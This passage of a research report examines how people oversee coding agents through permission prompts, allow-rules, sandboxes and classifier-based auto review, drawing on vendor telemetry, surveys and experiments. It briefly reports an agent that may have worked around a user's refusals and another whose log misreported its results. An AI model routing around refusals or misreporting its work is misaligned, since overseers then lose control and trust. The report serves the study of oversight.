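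There is some evidence that most prompts are for harmless actions. Software that reviews actions approves them about as often as people do, and fatigue can't explain its approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI in which Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests to act outside the sandbox. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built his own reviewer, which approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

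These reviewers' approval rates show that a rate of 97% is compatible with genuine review. They don't establish how often a careful person would approve, because the reviewers make mistakes and see different mixtures of actions.

Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't accept everything Claude proposes. This rate is weaker evidence that they ignore the commands in permission prompts, because approving a plan is a different decision from approving a command. A plan is in ordinary language, and a user may reject it simply because they prefer another approach. A permission prompt covers one step of a task the user already wants done, so there is usually less to disagree with.

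Ordinary telemetry doesn't identify which prompts were dangerous or how users answered them, so it can't show whether users approve prompts out of inattention or because the prompts are harmless. An experiment can supply that information by planting a dangerous command. When Anthropic tried this with paid testers, most of them approved the command.

### Rules that switch the prompts off

Users can also avoid prompts by creating allow-rules, which let Claude Code run matching commands without asking. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

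Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% "allow any shell command outright" and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. In practice, a rule that allows every Python command allows almost anything, because the interpreter will run whatever program the model writes, including one that deletes a folder or uploads a file.

It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. In the second, about a quarter of active users had a broad rule. Either would be a major weakness in a system that relies on prompts.

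Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both users who once turned off prompts for a harmless command and users who always run the agent without prompts.

A better measure of routine use is the share of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode, which was 25%. Some of these sessions may have run in a container or a VM, where turning off the prompts is reasonable. Anthropic publishes an example container for this purpose. The published figures don't separate these sessions from those that ran unprotected on the user's everyday computer, and that distinction matters most for judging the risk.

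Other companies have seen similar behavior. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with python. One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its approvals and sandbox turned off. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes users allowing whole shells, as well as the find command, which seems harmless but can run other programs on the files it finds. Cursor decided to build a sandbox instead of a more detailed list of permitted commands.

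Trębacz and colleagues attribute users' choices to friction from Codex's default sandbox, which stops for mundane network requests and simple Python scripts and so makes long unattended sessions hard to run. In response, some users switch to Full Access, and others write broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. This explanation is plausible and comes from people with access to the logs, but they give no figures for how many users did each of these things or why.

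### Settings files on GitHub

Outsiders can't see a vendor's telemetry, but they can read settings that users have published. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub. Each file lists the commands that Claude may run in one project without asking.

| What the file allowed without a prompt | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Finding files, with any options | 29.0% |
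| Deleting files | 22.2% |
| Downloading from or uploading to any web address with curl | 21.3% |
| Sending changes to GitHub | 19.7% |
| Running any Python program | 14.5% |
| Starting a new shell that can run anything | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. The software probably suggested many of the broad rules. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude offers to add a rule that covers them, and UpGuard notes that the suggested rule may permit a command with any inputs. A user who accepts such a rule after approving several harmless downloads may not realize that it also lets the same command upload their passwords.

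These percentages are shares of files, though UpGuard sometimes calls them users, and someone with ten projects can contribute ten files. The sample also leaves out people who never created a rule, since they may have no such file, which makes broad permissions look more common than they are. But Claude Code can also take rules from a user's general settings or from an employer, so more than 1.1% of these users may have forbidden something.

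The sample isn't random either. Programmers normally keep these files out of the projects they publish, so the people in the sample may be less careful than most, or may have thought the files were harmless. UpGuard doesn't explain how it searched. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, ranked by relevance, as *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out, so even a very large collection can be unrepresentative.

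*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched for permissions in 10,008 public projects that contained configuration files for AI agents and found only 31 genuine matches, or under 1%. This is much lower than UpGuard's count but measures something different, because many such files contain only written instructions for the agent, whereas UpGuard collected only files made to hold permissions. The search may also have missed some permissions, since the formats have no standard way of writing them. The paper calls its result indicative.

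### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as trust growing gradually, which is probably part of the explanation. But the comparison covered only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been unusually willing to let it run from the start.

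Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for the interruptions make this less reassuring. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to give Claude technical information or correct it (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have stopped one. Claude assigned these categories itself by reading the sessions. The categories show that people watch whether the work is going well, but a person watching for that may be too slow to prevent a deletion. Shumer interrupted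 Codex after most of his files were already gone.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among businesses and developers who build their own agents on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This fits the idea that most prompts are harmless, although Claude made these judgments too and couldn't always tell a real action from a test. Even at 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight irreversible ones.

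### How a boundary removes prompts

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported that the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Without a sandbox, Claude Code has to prompt the user before running most commands, because a command that looks harmless may reach files or websites the user didn't expect. A sandboxed command can start immediately, and the user has to make a decision only if the operating system blocks it from crossing the sandbox's boundary.

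For example, the freelancer's agent might need to run a program on each of sixty invoices to extract the text. This could produce sixty prompts without a sandbox or an allow-rule, but none in a sandbox that includes the two folders. If the program is missing and the agent tries to download it, the freelancer sees one prompt about an unfamiliar website.

A sandbox may also make the remaining prompts more worth reading. Suppose 1,000 prompts include two dangerous ones, both involving an outside server. If the sandbox removes 840 harmless prompts, the dangerous share rises from one in 500 to one in 80. Anthropic hasn't published approval rates for the prompts that remain, so it's unclear whether users read them more carefully.

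Some of the prompts that the sandbox removed could have been useful. For example, a command that overwrites the invoices runs without a prompt because it stays inside the boundary. Anthropic gives few details about the 84%, such as how many employees used the sandbox, for how long or on what work. If employees chose whether to turn it on, those whose work fitted inside it may have been the most likely to use it. The figure measures only the number of prompts, not whether people finished more work or suffered less harm.

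OpenAI's data also suggest that most coding work can be done inside a sandbox. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in Codex's default sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but the auto-review classifier reviewed them instead and refused only seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the proportions depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

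### How many people use a sandbox

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the share of Claude Code users who turn on its optional sandbox. This is a serious gap, because without that figure we can't tell how many users benefit from the sandbox's 84% reduction in prompts. Sandbox use can't be inferred from the figures for bypass mode, since a user can turn off prompts with or without a sandbox.

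OpenAI also doesn't seem to have published how many Codex users keep the sandbox that it turns on by default. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in the Codex desktop app at OpenAI. Because this measure counts tokens rather than users, a few people running long tasks could account for much of it. It is also weak evidence of what people would choose for themselves, because OpenAI's administrators can stop staff from selecting Full Access.

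*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, which Cursor published in February 2026, comes closest to giving an adoption rate for sandboxing. About a third of all requests to Cursor ran in its sandbox at the time, and sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than others. The one-third figure is a share of requests, not users, and some users may not have had the option, because Cursor first released the sandbox only for individual plans on Macs.

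There is even less information about OpenClaw, with no published count of how many users turn on its sandbox. Internet scans have found tens of thousands of exposed instances, but they detect whether a computer accepts outside connections, not what the agent on it is allowed to do.

| Agent | Sandbox by default? | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No published share of users |
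| Codex | Yes | No published share for outside users; 93% of actions stayed inside it in a snapshot from OpenAI |
| Cursor | Yes in Auto-review, for commands that can run in one | About a third of requests in early 2026 |
| OpenClaw | No | No published share of users |

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A grading model scored severity from 0 to 10, and harm counted as serious at 7 or above. Deleting records from a company's live database is an example of a 7. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

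These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not rates of harm in ordinary use, and the way the safety systems select sessions could create a gap by itself. Suppose each setting had 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each caused serious harm and were flagged. If the systems also flagged 357 harmless sessions with manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would contain serious harm. If they flagged 976 harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because agents there run for longer and do more that looks suspicious, the share would be 2.4%, even though the two settings were equally dangerous. Selection could also make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is, and the published figures don't show which effect occurred.

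The manual group may have included many actions that nobody approved, as well as the riskier work that some people prefer to approve by hand. A user with a broad allow-rule can work in manual mode while Claude runs Python programs without asking. Auto mode ignores such rules, so the classifier can review those programs. Part of auto mode's apparent advantage could therefore come from reviewing actions that would otherwise run unchecked. That would be a real benefit, but it wouldn't show that the classifier is better than a person who reads every command.

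Anthropic didn't report how many sessions it graded, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference could be chance. The model may also have misjudged what users wanted. And Anthropic didn't compare sessions with and without a sandbox, so the results can't show whether isolation would have prevented more of the harm than auto mode did.

### The power of defaults

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. It also stopped charging those customers for running the classifier. People who had already chosen another default might see a one-time prompt to switch, and the change didn't affect anyone with a pinned setting. Companies on the Enterprise plan still had to turn auto mode on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change that.

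A default matters because many people never change it. When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, new users kept at least some manual approval in about 80% of their sessions. But that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the default, since new users may also have wanted to be cautious. A better test would compare how people used each mode before and after August 14, but Anthropic hasn't published the data needed for this. The data would show whether fewer sessions now start in bypass mode, or whether auto mode has mostly replaced manual approval.

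Use inside companies is also poor evidence of preference, because employees may be keeping the default. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person uses auto mode" at the company, but auto mode is the default there. Garner Health also made it the default for all 550 employees, so widespread use there may reflect an administrator's decision.

In Cursor, a default can affect even users who have already chosen a setting. By June 2026, Cursor's documentation listed Auto-review as the default, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). This mode runs commands in a sandbox where possible and sends most others to a classifier. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user complained that their setting kept changing to Auto-review. The reply explained that the dialog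 asking permission to run a command also had an "Enable Auto-review" option, already ticked. Anyone who clicked Run without unticking it changed their setting for all later work.

Another user objected that this violated their consent. The person who replied in *Run mode not respected* agreed that the design wasn't clear enough, but pointed out that Auto-review still checks risky commands. Those checks may make it safer than the setting some users had before. Because some users missed the ticked box, the number of people using Auto-review overstates how many chose it. Users who approve commands without reading them are the most likely to have missed it.

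Companies can also use defaults to limit what an agent can reach. Zed, another code editor, now runs its agent's terminal commands and web requests in a sandbox unless the user changes the setting. The sandbox stops the agent from making network requests or writing outside the project. Anthropic's change in August, by contrast, replaced most prompts with a classifier but left Claude Code's sandbox off.

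In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans, starting the following week. Many users of those apps don't write code, but the evidence Anthropic published for the change came from Claude Code. A programmer may refuse a command because they recognize what it would delete, while someone who can't read it may approve it out of trust or refuse it out of caution. The number of non-programmers using agents is growing, and according to The Next Web, people who aren't developers already make up about 20% of Codex's five million weekly users. There seem to be no published figures on how often they approve prompts or turn the sandbox off.

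## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to security friction

Experiments can show whether people would notice a dangerous request, which telemetry can't. Most of these experiments test friction that interrupts people while they work. Much less research covers friction at setup, such as preparing a container, or limits that protect people without their noticing.

### The swapped command

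In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

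Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to allow a command before it ran would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone would have stopped, and the person would have had to answer every prompt.

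The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 6 of those 116 commands, but would have refused about 16 at their overall rate of 13.6%. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and software, which makes a person less useful as a second check. These testers had been answering routine prompts, though, and someone who saw only a few unusual requests a day might catch more.

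Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. By that point, testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than people refuse prompts of all kinds in ordinary use of Claude Code (about 3%).

Approval fatigue is probably the main reason for the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Testers who had answered more than 50 prompts may have been quick to approve commands from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late.

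### How far the result applies

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A person may reasonably approve a command that would delete the home folder on someone else's disposable computer, but might refuse the same command at home. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published a week before making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. It described the commands as clearly dangerous but didn't list them. The classifier looks for commands that don't fit the user's task, and a command swapped in from outside has little to do with it. Accidents are harder to spot because the harmful command usually seems to serve the task. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier caught a smaller share of overeager actions.

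Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it's unclear how much of the 13.6% came from recognizing danger and how much from refusing prompts more or less at random.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on people to read a long series of prompts, but it compared prompts only with a classifier, not with a sandbox. A sandbox would have reduced the number of prompts, and the operating system would have stopped some of the 910 commands that testers approved, depending on which files and servers those commands needed.

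### People who don't write software

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven of the actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond that. The prompts described each action in everyday language.

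Yan compared three arrangements. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven excessive ones. People in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person, including setup |
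|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people used them to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Perhaps people felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they applied to without needing anyone's attention, but people chose "never" for only 16 rules.

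In the second group, people approved 46% of the excessive actions even though the model had flagged all of them. A classifier that refers doubtful actions to the user can therefore lose much of its benefit. Claude Code's auto mode usually avoids this by blocking the action and letting the agent look for another way.

Yan's participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did, but those asked to approve each action still allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Their task was easier in some ways, because they read plain descriptions instead of commands, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. For the freelancer with the invoices, a prompt saying that the agent wants to send a password file to an unfamiliar website might well work better than one showing the shell command.

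Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many would welcome. The differences between the groups also need some caution because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group did reliably worse than the group approving everything, but not reliably worse than the group with model review.

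People in all three groups felt they had a lot of control. The group with the weakest protection didn't feel reliably less in control than the others.

### Watching an agent work

A user can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, doing another eight. Each website contained a manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data. While watching, they could pause the recording or reject the agent's actions.

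According to the paper's text, supervision improved results in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows better results in ten, no difference in four and worse results in two. The largest gain was on the ticked box, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising the agent. Many stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, and so avoided tricks they hadn't spotted. Participants also nearly always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This is more encouraging than the result with the swapped command, perhaps because the requests were rare and came at moments that clearly mattered.

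Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked.

A detailed record of an agent's actions doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that works in a web browser. On a question about the cost of aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

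Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. The samples are small, but the result is a reason not to judge a safety display by how confident its users feel.

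*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who programmed with an agent. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects in the agent's code that the visible checks didn't catch. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faulty code when a check failed.

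A visible failure also made people more careful, though not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 if a task with correct code came in between. These counts are small, and reviewing code isn't the same as answering a permission prompt. But the results suggest that an alarming incident may improve a user's attention only briefly.

The tasks were in Python, and advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so people may not become better supervisors just by using agents for longer. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users misunderstood when and why they had to take over from the agent.

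People accept some interruptions. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. 81% preferred to confirm the work at chosen points along the way instead of only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time that way. An early check can save time overall if the user avoids redoing later steps, but a prompt about a harmless command has no such benefit for the person answering it.

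### What people say they do

Developers describe themselves as fairly cautious in surveys. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% of technology workers said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different people, and someone can turn off the permission prompts and still watch the screen.

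Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

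More than three quarters of survey respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that should have prompted that scrutiny. The testers were different people in a different setting, so the experiment doesn't prove the survey answers wrong. But people can believe they read prompts carefully and still miss a dangerous one.

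Yan's study compares preferences with outcomes more directly, because participants first said how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the group that approved every action, the outcome matched the preference stated minutes earlier about 75% of the time. What people say in surveys about imagined agents may also differ from what they would do. One such survey, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), recruited 205 people in the United States to make choices for a future personal assistant.

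In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention there. Isolation may therefore partly replace a user's caution instead of adding to it. This makes sense if the environment contains nothing valuable, but someone who has mounted their whole home folder in a container could approve more requests than they would on the host, even though the same files are at risk.

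Half of those surveyed said they set limits for the agent in advance. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also found this practice among 17 experienced developers, along with planning with the agent, watching it and reviewing its work afterwards. The limits can be written instructions, which an agent may ignore, rather than sandboxes, so the survey figure doesn't show how many people isolate their agents.

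One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a fault. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Refusing one command doesn't stop the agent from trying to get the same result with another. A sandbox that blocks the underlying file or server would block every command that tries to reach it.

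### Who sets up a sandbox

Prasakis provides the best available figures on setup, from a survey that also covered people who had never used a sandbox. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 (38%) were running them in some kind of isolation, 7 (10%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51%) had never done so. A third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, and Prasakis thinks the true share of users with a sandbox is probably much lower.

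People who had never used isolation could give several reasons.

| Reason | People, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of a good option | 11 |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 |
| Agent's built-in sandbox is enough | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Difficulty comes last because most of these people had never got far enough to meet any friction. Making the sandbox easier to install would do little for them unless someone also told them about it or turned it on for them. Effort mattered more to people who had tried a sandbox, and six of the seven who had stopped using one said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

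The count of seven people who relied on a built-in sandbox may not match the number who were using one. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, so some of its users may well have had protection they didn't report. Users of Claude Code, the most popular agent in the survey, would have had to turn the sandbox on themselves, so some may have relied on protection they didn't have.

Of the 33 people who had ever used isolation, 26 were still using it, but Prasakis didn't report how long they had used it or whether they turned it off for some tasks.

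### What happened on Windows, Android and the Mac

Operating systems used each kind of friction before agents arrived. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov studied 45 users of Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010). Users could limit their programs by working in an account without administrator rights, which took some setup, or by keeping an administrator account and answering User Account Control prompts. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% didn't know the benefits of an account without those rights. Many also failed to use the prompts properly. As with Prasakis's non-users, lack of awareness seems to have kept people from the safer setup at least as much as inconvenience did.

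Android originally showed an app's list of permissions once, during installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 users and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list during installation, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. The list appeared far less often than an agent's prompts do, so repetition can't be the whole reason people ignore such requests. To make a real choice, they also have to understand the request and have a realistic alternative. Android users at the time could only accept the whole list or give up the app.

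Operating system makers have also reduced friction after complaints. In 2024, test versions of macOS 15 asked people every week to confirm that an app could still record the screen. Apple changed this to once a month before the public release. Apple evidently thought weekly prompts were too frequent, but the change doesn't show whether either schedule led people to withdraw access they no longer wanted to give.

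Apple also requires apps in its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox, a limit most people never notice because developers do the work of fitting their apps inside it. Someone who installs a sandboxed calculator has nothing to configure, and opening a file in the usual way gives a sandboxed app access to that file. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger et al., 2019) found that sandboxing was the norm in the store but uncommon among Mac apps distributed elsewhere, where Apple doesn't require it. Developers mostly left it out when they had the choice, even though they understand the technology better than their users do.

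This is the strongest precedent for turning an agent's sandbox on by default, but it only partly applies. A developer knows what a calculator has to do and can test it inside the sandbox before anyone installs it. An agent's tasks change from day to day, so even if the sandbox never interferes with renaming invoices, the user will eventually ask for something it blocks. The user may respond to the interruption by allowing access to one more folder or by turning the sandbox off for good.

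No published study appears to have tested which of these things ordinary users do, or whether they keep an agent's sandbox on. Prasakis asked mostly technical people about their habits, Yan's participants had no sandbox to turn off, and the older studies concern software that didn't write its own commands.
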